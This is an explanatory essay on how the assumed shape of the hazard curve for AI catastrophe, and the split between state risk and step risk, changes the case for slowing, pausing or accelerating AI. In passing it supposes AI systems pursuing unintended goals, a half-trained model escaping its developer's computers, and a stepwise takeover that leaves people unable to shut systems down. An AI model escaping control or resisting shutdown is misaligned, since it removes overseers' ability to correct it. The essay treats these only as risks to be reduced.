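# How the assumed shape of the AI catastrophe hazard curve changes strategy

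## Hazard rates, cumulative risk and four shapes of curve

A hazard curve shows the chance that an event happens at each moment, given that it has not happened yet. Insurers, doctors and engineers have long used such curves. Economists and AI researchers now draw them for a catastrophe in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people permanently lose control of them.

Most public discussion of AI catastrophe uses a single number, which insiders call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number often comes without a time frame. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent may expect nearly all of it to fall within three years or to build up slowly over decades, and those two views call for quite different behaviour.

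The timing of the risk affects whether to delay AI. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposes slowing the leading US companies, especially late in the process, when they think haste does the most harm. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) take close to the opposite view for technology in general. They argue that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Timing also affects when to fund safety work, since protection is no use after the danger has passed, and how large the total risk is, since the total depends on which years are counted.

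### What counts as a catastrophe

Hazard rates make sense only for an event that can happen once. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, uses the term only for first failures among parts that nobody repairs. Irreversible loss of control also can happen only once. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines the catastrophe as irreversible loss of control, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calls the loss "absorbing", a term from probability theory for a state that a system can enter but never leave.

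Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a narrower event, one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. A world where AI systems rule and people live on comfortably would meet Gan's definition but not theirs. Some respondents to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, remarked that disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe. Gan's definition is more convenient for hazard curves because it also includes takeovers that end in extinction.

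Other well-known thresholds are far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about events in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* asks about events with at least 10 million deaths. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A society can suffer an event of that size one year and another the next. A hazard curve can still describe the wait for the first such event, but its height has little to do with the height of the curve for permanent loss of control.

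Even a permanent event can be hard to date. As the AI Futures Project points out, an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. An early marker might be the day a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre. A late one might be a billion deaths, by which time governments may long since have lost the power to intervene. The choice of marker hardly matters over a century, but it could matter a good deal if the dangerous period lasts a year and a half, the length of takeoff in the group's worked example.

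### From hazard rate to probability

The hazard rate at time t, written h(t), is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened before t. NIST compares it to a speedometer. A car going 45 miles an hour may slow down a second later, and a hazard of 1 percent a month may likewise change by the next month.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period, or the area under the curve:

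H(T) = ∫ h(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

The survival probability, S, is the chance of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe. P is the chance of having one. Then

S = e^(−H) and P = 1 − e^(−H)

The exponential comes from multiplying survival probabilities. If the period is divided into short steps of length Δ, a world that reaches the start of a step survives it with probability of about 1 − hΔ. It has to survive every step to survive the period, so these probabilities multiply. When the steps are short, each factor is close to e^(−hΔ). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the hΔ terms sum to H as the steps shrink, so the probability of surviving the whole period is e^(−H).

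Gan uses the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3 percent. Adding the monthly figures would give 12 percent, which is too high because the twelfth month's 1 percent applies only to worlds that reach that month, and about one in ten does not. Over ten years, addition gives an impossible 120 percent, while the formula gives about 70 percent.

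Hazards from separate sources also add up. NIST gives the rule that when a system needs all of its independent components to work, its survival probability is the product of theirs, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The AI Futures Project suggests a regulatory cap of about 1 percent existential risk a month for each company. If three companies ran at that cap independently, the joint hazard would be 3 percent a month, H over a year would be 0.36, and the probability of catastrophe within the year would be about 30 percent.

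The cumulative hazard H and the probability P are nearly equal for small risks, so confusing them only matters when the risk is large. A 75 percent probability corresponds to H = ln 4, or 1.386. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) suggests reading H as the number of events to expect if the event could repeat, which explains how it can exceed one. If safety work halves the hazard at every moment, H drops to 0.693 and the probability falls from 75 to 50 percent, a smaller fall than most people would expect from "half the risk". If the probability started at 2 percent, the same work would reduce it to almost exactly 1 percent.

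### The hazard in a year and the chance of that year as seen from today

The probability, as seen from today, that the catastrophe happens in some future year is lower than the hazard in that year, because the world must first reach that year without a catastrophe. *Statistical approaches to identifying significant differences in predictive performance*, a paper on medical survival data, gives the relation as h(t) = f(t) / S(t), where h(t) is the hazard, f(t) is the probability density from the starting point, and S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t. This rearranges to f(t) = h(t) × S(t).

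If the hazard stays at 1 percent a month for ten years, a world that enters any of those years intact has an 11 percent chance of catastrophe during that year. As seen from today, the chance of catastrophe is 11 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second (0.887 × 0.113) and less than 4 percent in the tenth. The later figures are lower only because catastrophe may already have happened by then.

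The probabilities a forecaster assigns to a catastrophe in each coming year can shrink even if the hazard rate does not. The hazard rate for a given year is that year's probability divided by the chance of reaching the year without a catastrophe.

### Where the curves come from

NIST traces reliability theory to nineteenth-century insurers, who had to price policies on ships and lives. The theory's best-known picture is the bathtub curve. New products fail often at first because of manufacturing defects, and this early hazard falls over weeks or months. The hazard then stays flat for most of a product's working life and rises again as parts wear out.

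Medical researchers use the same mathematics and call it survival analysis. In their introduction for cancer researchers, Clark and colleagues give examples of four hazard curves. The hazard is roughly constant for healthy people, rises for leukaemia patients, falls for patients recovering from surgery, and rises and then falls for tuberculosis patients. These four shapes are also the ones that matter for AI. The bathtub curve joins the falling, constant and rising shapes in that order, and the tuberculosis curve is something like an upside-down bathtub.

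AI risk lacks the failure data that engineers use to estimate hazards. An engineer estimates the hazard in month 13 by counting the units that entered the month and the units that failed during it. The precision of such estimates depends on the number of failures, so NIST considers a test in which five units out of ten fail more informative than one in which two out of a thousand do. Even with 825 ovarian cancer patients, most of whom died during follow-up, Clark and colleagues had to smooth an erratic hazard curve before they could see its shape. Permanent loss of control to AI has not happened, and we have only one world to observe. People therefore have to infer the curve's shape from argument, which is why those who look at the same world can draw such different curves.

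### Four shapes

A constant hazard, h(t) = λ, is a flat line. The cumulative hazard grows linearly, H = λT, and the average wait for the event is 1/λ. The risk in the next year is the same no matter how long we have already survived.

A rising hazard curve increases indefinitely. The growth is often modeled as exponential, h(t) = h₀e^(gt), so the hazard doubles every ln 2 / g years and the cumulative hazard over T years is H = h₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g. Human mortality roughly follows this pattern, with a constant part plus a part that grows exponentially with age. The essay *Survivorship curves and existential risk* gives some reason to think humanity as a whole faces a similar pattern, since each newly invented dangerous technology adds to the existing hazards.

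A declining hazard is highest at the start. Reversing the sign of the exponent gives h(t) = h₀e^(−gt) and a cumulative hazard of H = h₀(1 − e^(−gT))/g, which never exceeds h₀/g, however long the period T.

A peaked hazard rises and then falls. The simplest version has two levels, h_high between dates a and b and h_low at all other times, so that over T years H = h_high(b − a) + h_low(T − b + a). A series of flat segments can approximate any curve, as NIST notes, and keeps the arithmetic easy, though real danger is unlikely to change so abruptly. When most of the total hazard lies between a and b, that interval is an acute period.

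Statisticians often fit a Weibull curve, h(t) = (k/c)(t/c)^(k−1), where c sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard rises if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1 and declines if k is below 1, but no value of k produces a peak. The choice of shape can change a model's predictions. The philosopher Toby Ord had used a constant hazard to model how AI agents fail at long tasks, as the simplest assumption that fitted the data reasonably well. Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve and found that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Ord concluded that, compared with his earlier model's predictions, agents do better on tasks longer than the length at which they succeed half the time, and worse on shorter ones.

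Over an unlimited future, the shape of the hazard curve determines whether permanent survival is possible. Medical statisticians can assume that S eventually falls to zero, because every patient dies, but this may not be true of a civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that the chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if the cumulative hazard over all time is finite. A constant hazard does not meet this condition, however low it is, and neither does a rising one. An exponentially declining hazard does, but some declining hazards fall too slowly. A hazard of 1/(1 + t) falls for ever, yet its sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in the long run. A peaked curve meets the condition only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough after the peak, which rules out a curve that settles at a permanent floor of h_low.

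### Four curves with the same total

The following numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Each curve gives a 25 percent probability of catastrophe over 20 years, so each has a cumulative hazard of −ln 0.75 = 0.288. The constant curve spreads this hazard evenly over the 20 years. The rising curve doubles every five years, and the declining curve is its mirror image. The peaked curve puts four fifths of the hazard in years 5 to 10.

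| Shape | Hazard rate per year | Chance of catastrophe in the first year | In the first ten years | In the second ten, for a world that survives the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0144 throughout | 1.4% | 13% | 13% |
| Rising | from 0.0027 to 0.043 | 0.3% | 6% | 21% |
| Peaked | 0.046 in years 5 to 10, 0.0038 otherwise | 0.4% | 22% | 4% |
| Declining | from 0.043 to 0.0027 | 3.9% | 21% | 6% |

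The last column is calculated from the hazard in years 10 to 20. Under the rising curve, those years account for 0.230 of the total 0.288, and 1 − e^(−0.230) is about 21 percent. Under the peaked curve, they account for only 0.038, which gives 4 percent.

Four people who each assumed a different one of these curves would give the same probability of catastrophe over the next 20 years, but their estimates for the next 12 months would differ by a factor of up to fourteen. If ten years passed without a catastrophe, one of them should think most of the risk is still ahead, while another should think most of it has passed. Their safety budgets should also differ, because a programme that delivers its first protection in year ten can act on 80 percent of the cumulative hazard under the rising curve, 50 percent under the constant one, 20 percent under the declining one and 13 percent under the peaked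 one.

Ten years without a catastrophe would also do little to show which curve is right. The chance of surviving them is 94 percent on the rising curve, the highest of the four, and 78 percent on the peaked curve, the lowest. An observer who began with equal confidence in all four would raise the probability of the rising curve from 25 percent to 28 and lower that of the peaked curve to 23.

Even when the hazard curve is known, the effect of a delay depends on how the risk accrues. Suppose the world is in year six of the peaked curve and stops developing AI for a year. If risk accrues for as long as the world stays at that level of technology (state risk), the pause adds another year at a hazard rate of 0.046. If risk accrues with each advance (step risk), the pause adds none, and the world still faces the rest of the peak when development resumes.

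## Risk that grows with time and risk that grows with progress

Suppose the hazard will be 4 percent a year for the next ten years, while AI developers work through a fixed series of advances, and close to zero after that. The cumulative hazard is 0.4, which gives a 33 percent probability of catastrophe. Now suppose developers take twenty years to make the same advances. If the danger comes from living with the systems that exist at each stage, the probability rises to 55 percent because each stage lasts twice as long. The probability stays at 33 percent if the danger comes from the advances themselves, since their number hasn't changed.

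A curve drawn against the calendar looks the same in both cases, so it cannot predict the effect of a slowdown.

### State risk and step risk

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up with time, from step risk, which comes with each advance however long it takes. Ord calls step risk transition risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with asteroids. As long as no one can deflect them, a strike by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. People who face a state risk have a reason to get out of that state quickly. Step risk gives no general reason either to hurry or to wait.

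One way to classify a danger is to ask whether it would grow if the same change took twice as long. A nuclear stockpile is a clear state risk, since every extra year with missiles on alert brings more false alarms and crises. The first nuclear bomb test was a step risk. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and postponing the test by a year would not have changed whether it did.

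For AI, Gan counts training a stronger model as a step, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. He counts a deployed model as a state, because each month of use gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions.

These cases are harder to classify than the nuclear ones. A training run can last months. Running it on half as many chips for twice as long doesn't change the risk that the finished model will have goals nobody intended, but it does give a half-trained model more time to find a way out of the company's computers. Some of the step risk is therefore state risk on a short time scale. The risk from a deployed model can also resemble step risk. If the model has a flaw that would cause disaster in the first few weeks or not at all, a second year of use adds little danger. And if its developer updates it every few months, each update is another small step.

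People disagree about the mix of state and step risk. EA Forum suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a step risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom thought the state risk of waiting without advanced AI was low compared with the step risk of creating it. Gan assumes an even split between state and step risk in a numerical scenario that begins once AI can automate its own engineering.

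### Adding up the risk by technology level

With a little calculus we can separate the part of the cumulative hazard that depends on speed from the part that does not. Let A be the level of technology and v the speed at which it rises, in units of A per year. Let δ(A) be the state hazard, the chance of catastrophe per year spent at level A, and let k(A) be the step hazard, the chance per unit of advance. A world moving at speed v advances v units in a year, so its step hazard per year is k(A) × v. The hazard rate is then

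h(t) = δ(A) + k(A)v

Over a short interval dt, the world incurs a hazard of δ(A)dt + k(A)v dt. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so v dt equals dA, the amount of technology gained in the interval. For the same reason, dt equals dA/v. Putting dA/v into the state part and dA into the step part, and adding up over technology levels instead of years, gives

H = ∫ δ(A)/v dA + ∫ k(A) dA

The world spends time 1/v on each unit of technology, so the state part is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. The step part contains no v. Gan relies on this change of variables, as do Trammell and Aschenbrenner. It works as long as technology never slips backwards, so that the world passes through each level only once.

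Suppose the 0.4 in the opening example consists of 0.2 from states and 0.2 from steps. At normal speed, the probability of catastrophe is 33 percent. At half speed, the state part doubles to 0.4 and the step part stays at 0.2, so the total is 0.6 and the probability is 45 percent. At double speed, the state part falls to 0.1, so the total is 0.3 and the probability is 26 percent. More speed cannot bring the probability below 18 percent, the risk from the steps alone.

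Halving the speed of progress lowers the annual hazard from 4 percent to 3, because the world takes only half as many steps each year. But it raises the total risk, because the hazard lasts for twenty years instead of ten. A regulator who watched only the annual figure would wrongly conclude that the slowdown was working.

### When haste makes each step more dangerous

Under the assumption used so far, each advance carries the same risk no matter how quickly it is made. Many people who want to slow AI down would reject that assumption. A company that trains its next model before it understands the last one probably takes a bigger risk with each model than a company that waits.

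Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an exponent, ζ (zeta), to let the risk of each advance depend on the speed of progress, v. The step hazard per year is proportional to v^ζ, so the step hazard per unit of advance is proportional to v^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, each advance carries the same risk at any speed. If ζ is above 1, the annual step hazard is convex in speed, so doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard and makes each advance riskier. If ζ is below 1, advances that happen together are safer than the same advances in sequence.

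Let a be the total state risk at normal speed and b the total step risk, and measure v as a multiple of normal speed. Then

H = a/v + b × v^(ζ−1)

With a and b both at 0.2, as before, the probabilities of catastrophe are as follows.

| ζ | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed | Safest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 33% | 21% | as fast as possible |
| 1 | 45% | 33% | 26% | as fast as possible |
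| 2 | 39% | 33% | 39% | normal |
| 3 | 36% | 33% | 59% | 0.79 of normal |

A small slowdown from normal speed increases state risk in proportion to a and reduces step risk in proportion to (ζ − 1)b, so it lowers total risk when (ζ − 1)b is greater than a. Slowing down can therefore raise total risk even if haste makes steps more dangerous, because the longer exposure can add more risk than the safer steps remove. If state and step risk are equal at normal speed, a small slowdown helps only when ζ is above 2. Even when ζ is 3, slowing to half speed in this case makes total risk higher than at normal speed.

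The result depends heavily on the mix of state risk and step risk. If the same total of 0.4 consists of 0.02 from states and 0.38 from steps, and ζ is 2, the safest speed is a little under a quarter of normal. Slowing to that speed cuts the probability of catastrophe from 33 percent to 16 percent. Two people could therefore agree on the hazard curve and on how much haste adds to the risk, but disagree about a slowdown because one thinks the danger comes from deployed systems and the other thinks it comes from training runs.

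### The case for acceleration

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. They assume that technology advances without limit, that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and that no level is perfectly safe. They also assume that acceleration is sector-neutral, meaning that it equally speeds up everything that affects the hazard, including both vaccines and engineered pathogens. The world then passes through the same sequence of stages in less time.

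On these assumptions, only the term δ(A)/v remains in the formula for H. Speeding up over some range of technology shrinks this term over that range and changes nothing elsewhere, so the cumulative hazard falls, even if the next stages are more dangerous than the present one. Accelerating into those stages raises the hazard now, and people living at the time may well think it a mistake, but without the acceleration the world would still have to pass through them and would spend longer in them.

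The conclusion holds only if the cumulative hazard over all time is finite. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration cannot change that, though a permanent one sometimes can. Suppose the hazard at level A is 1/(1 + A). If A rises from zero by one unit a year, the hazard after t years is 1/(1 + t), which falls too slowly to allow permanent survival. If A rises exponentially, as e^t − 1, the hazard is e^(−t), the cumulative hazard is 1, and the world has a 37 percent chance of surviving forever.

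A permanent halt has the opposite effect, because it leaves the world with a constant hazard that it cannot survive forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask the reader to imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would presumably end in disaster.

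The benefit of a realistic acceleration may be small. In an illustrative simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year and get a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

They then turn to step risk. If each advance carries a fixed risk, as in Russian roulette, acceleration brings the risks forward but leaves their total unchanged. The economist Charles Jones has used this comparison in his models of dangerous technology. If the step hazard is convex in speed, faster growth adds to the total, and the growth rate that minimises total risk is finite. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they write of this rate that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, an essay from a business newsletter).

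The reason is that the a/v term in H grows without limit as v approaches zero, so some positive speed is always safer than slowing toward a stop. But that speed can be far below normal. With a state risk of 0.002, a step risk of 0.2 and ζ at 2, the safest speed is a tenth of normal, and slowing to it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 18 percent to 4 percent. Someone who believed those numbers could accept the theorem and still want AI companies to move ten times more slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's stronger claim, that the safest rate could well be high, depends on how large the state risk is, not just on whether it exists.

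2PM goes further and concludes that once danger exists, a pause only lengthens exposure. The passage it quotes from the paper does not support this, and also allows that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk because the most advanced experiments never take place.

In the paper's later models, safety policy strengthens the case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who gives up more consumption for safety as society gets richer, which can make the hazard rise and then fall (their "existential risk Kuznets curve"). Faster progress also prompts this planner to tighten safety policy, so acceleration can reduce total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. Much depends on whether one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective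 equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model exaggerates the savings from running experiments at the same time.

*Book Review*, an essay on an earlier draft of the paper, reports the researcher Carl Shulman's objection to the planner. He argues that a world that made policy as well as the planner does would have prepared for COVID-19 after SARS, and would not put competitive pressure on firms or countries to take AI risks that fall on everyone else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

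### Speeding up AI alone

People who call for slower AI development seldom ask for slower vaccine research too, so the theorem about sector-neutral acceleration does not cover their proposal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say so explicitly, and they suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of research.

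Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that it could give AI safety research more time without delaying everything else. In the formula, a selective slowdown changes δ(A) and k(A) themselves, because the world reaches each level of AI with better defences than it otherwise would.

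The same paper also gives an argument for speeding up AI in particular. Synthetic biology and other new technologies bring their own step risks. If superintelligent AI comes late, the world has to survive those steps and then the AI step. If it comes early and people keep control of it, it may protect them from the other risks. Suppose the AI step carries a hazard of 0.2 and the biological one 0.1. Facing both gives a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, while facing only the AI step gives 18 percent. This advantage disappears if rushing raises the hazard of the AI step from 0.2 to 0.3, which is plausible if safety researchers have several fewer years to work.

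### Safety work and the calendar

Some protection accumulates with time, whatever the pace of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this overturns their own result. The hazard is the technology level multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)^(−2), that shrinks over time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of permanent survival is 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. The faster growth is fatal because the safety factor does not shrink any faster to offset it.

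Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines state risk, step risk and safety knowledge in one formula. In the notation used here, with safety research proceeding at a steady rate, it is

H = ∫ [δ(A)/v + k(A)] × e^(−σt(A)) dA

where t(A) is the date on which the world reaches level A, and σ is the rate at which safety research reduces the hazard. An extra month of delay adds a month of state hazard at the current level. It also multiplies all the hazard still ahead, state and step alike, by e^(−σ).

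The example with equal state and step risk shows how much safety research has to reduce the hazard for half speed to be safer. Before counting any protection from research, the hazard is 4 percent a year for ten years at normal speed, or 3 percent a year for twenty years at half speed. With research included, the first decade at half speed carries three quarters of the total risk at normal speed. The second decade repeats the first, with every hazard multiplied by the fraction that remains after ten years of research. Half speed is safer if the second decade adds less than the remaining quarter, which is a third of the first decade's risk. A decade of research therefore has to remove more than two thirds of the hazard, or a little over 10 percent of what remains each year.

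Nobody knows whether safety research is that productive. Gan proves that if it produces nothing, a constant cap on the share of computing power used for capability research raises the cumulative hazard whenever there is any state risk. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has given a reason to think that time is especially valuable to safety researchers. According to *Book Review*'s summary of his argument, the work of building an unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of building a safe one, and extra computing power also helps the unsafe project more. Faster growth would then widen the gap between the two projects.

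However, researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them. To the extent that they do, safety knowledge depends on the level of technology as well as on time, and slowing AI development also slows the safety research that was meant to justify the slowdown.

### Slowing down and stopping

A world that slows progress still takes every step eventually, unless it stops for good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a complete halt is the safest path when all the risk comes from steps. A temporary pause makes the remaining steps less dangerous only if something improves in the meantime.

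When both kinds of risk are present, whether stopping is safer than continuing depends on how far ahead one looks. In the example with equal state and step risk, suppose the world stops at the start, where the state hazard is 2 percent a year. If it continued at normal speed instead, it would accumulate a hazard of 0.4 over ten years and then be safe. The halted world reaches 0.4 after twenty years, and its hazard keeps accumulating, so stopping gives the better chance of survival only over horizons shorter than twenty years. If the state hazard at the stopping point is only 0.1 percent a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present day, stopping remains safer for 400 years.

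The theorem is about the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, so 400 extra years of safety don't affect its result if a catastrophe follows. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could accept the proof and still prefer to stop. A halt that covered only AI would also let medicine, diplomacy and other safety work continue, so the 0.1 percent need not stay constant for 400 years.

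## Constant hazard

If the hazard is constant, a world that has survived for fifty years faces the same danger in its next year as it did in its first. With a hazard of λ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt). For a world that has already reached year t, the chance of surviving another s years is

S(t + s) / S(t) = e^(−λ(t + s)) / e^(−λt) = e^(−λs)

The t cancels, so past survival makes no difference. Statisticians call this property memorylessness.

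At a constant hazard λ of 1 percent a year, the expected survival time, 1/λ, is 100 years. After 300 years without a catastrophe, the expected remaining time is still 100 years. The probability of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after 69 years, 63 percent after 100 and 99.3 percent after 500. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that even a future in which well-behaved AI runs the economy for people's benefit would eventually end in extinction if a small constant hazard remained from other sources.

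Someone who doesn't know λ can learn about it from past survival, so their estimate of the hazard can fall even though the hazard itself is constant. An observer who thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 4 percent a year should put next year's risk at about 2 percent. After fifty years without a catastrophe, that estimate should fall to about 0.6 percent, because a world with the higher hazard would have had only a 14 percent chance of lasting that long.

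### Why people assume it

A constant hazard is a natural default for someone who has no reason to think one year more dangerous than another. It can also be specified with a single number. If the hazard is constant, a 33 percent risk over 40 years implies a risk of about 1 percent a year, or 9.5 percent a decade.

Economists also like a constant hazard because it is easy to add to their models. These models usually discount future welfare by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. A constant hazard λ multiplies this by e^(−λt), which is the same as raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + λ. In an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden (2024) explains that a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from sources other than AI is equivalent to discounting the future by 1 percent a year.

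A constant hazard per year behaves like state risk, which accumulates with time. If the probability is instead constant per step, the risk is step risk, and the yearly hazard depends on how many steps developers take. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised this point by imagining a thousand-year halt to growth. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year would give a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over that period, but the commenter expected the hazard to drop to almost nothing because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies.

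### What a century of safety is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a constant hazard to argue that high existential risk weakens the case for treating its reduction as overwhelmingly important. This challenges the common view that reducing risk is more valuable when the risk is higher.

He starts from a model by Ord with three premises. Every century of human existence has the same value, v (here a value, not a speed). Every century carries the same risk, r. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the future is worth

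v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries at a risk of 20 percent a century (a hazard of about 0.22 percent a year) and 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1 percent a century.

Now suppose someone can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but cannot affect later centuries. This raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. A world that survives gets this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which comes to v/r in total. The action is therefore worth

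fr × v/r = fv

Under a constant hazard, the value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. A higher r means that the action prevents more risk, but also that the world it saves will probably not last as long, and these two effects cancel. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value whether r is 20 percent or 2 percent, and removing all of it is worth exactly one century's value. If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when r is higher. A one-point reduction is worth 0.05v when r is 20 percent and 0.5v when r is 2 percent.

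A century of life for the whole world is still very valuable. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing risk has astronomical value, enough for even a minute reduction to outweigh most other good causes. In this model, cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of that life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. He also allows that some safety work may be worth its cost for people alive today. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses this kind of benefit to estimate a safety budget.

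Later centuries may be better or more populous than this one, so Thorstad lets value grow first in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, and then in proportion to the square of that number. Under these two assumptions, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth the following:

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
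| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Growth makes the reduction more valuable, but the largest gains go to optimists, who expect people to be around to enjoy the later centuries.

Exponential growth can overturn the result. If value is multiplied by *a* each century, the sum becomes infinite once *a* reaches 1/(1 − *r*). At a risk of 20 percent a century, growth of 0.22 percent a year is enough. Thorstad thinks endless exponential growth is implausible. If GDP per head kept growing at 2.1 percent a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Welfare also grows more slowly than wealth, since someone a million times richer is not a million times better off.

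The second reply is that safety work can have lasting effects. If an action removes a fraction f of the risk in every century, its value is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

The value of permanently reducing risk has no upper limit, since removing all risk for ever would be infinitely valuable. But at a risk of 20 percent a century, a permanent 10 percent cut is worth only five ninths of a century, and a permanent 90 percent cut is worth 45 centuries. In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Gillen replied that aligned AI should permanently reduce the other existential risks, and that people today can probably influence how it is built. Another commenter, titotal, calculated that if AI permanently halved a 20 percent risk, the value of the future would rise from 4 centuries to 9. That gain is good but hardly astronomical, so Gillen's argument works only if AI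 removes nearly all of the remaining risk.

The third premise, that every catastrophe is an extinction, fits AI less well, since people might survive a takeover. If each century after the catastrophe is worth w, the result changes from fv to f(v − w). Prevention is then less valuable if a takeover leaves people comfortable, and more valuable if it makes their lives worse than death. The formula still doesn't include r.

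### How long to run a dangerous AI

Thorstad's hazard continues no matter what people do. The hazard in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) is also constant, but it lasts only while people use the AI. Jones asks how long a benevolent planner should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and extinction has a constant hazard λ. After T years of use, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−λT). To keep things simple, all of the growth and all of the risk arrive at once, and consumption then stays constant for ever. The planner chooses T to maximise

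e^(−λT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consumption c, and death counts as zero. Running the AI slightly longer puts all of that welfare at risk, at a cost of λu(c). It also raises consumption, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/λ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and get less from each extra dollar.

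With growth of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent, g/λ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the curvature of u, which Jones measures with a parameter γ. When γ is 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. When γ is 2, welfare is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set to 1, so it is 6 today and can never pass 7.

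| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the hazard is 2 percent, g/λ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on under any of the three curvatures. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up", and the best policy changes between them, at about 1.7 percent.

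Safer AI can lead the planner to accept more total risk. If the hazard falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a planner with logarithmic welfare runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the chance of extinction rises from 33 to 50 percent. With γ at 2, the chance rises only from about 4 to 5 percent. The planner is better off in both cases, but someone who cared only about survival would be worse off.

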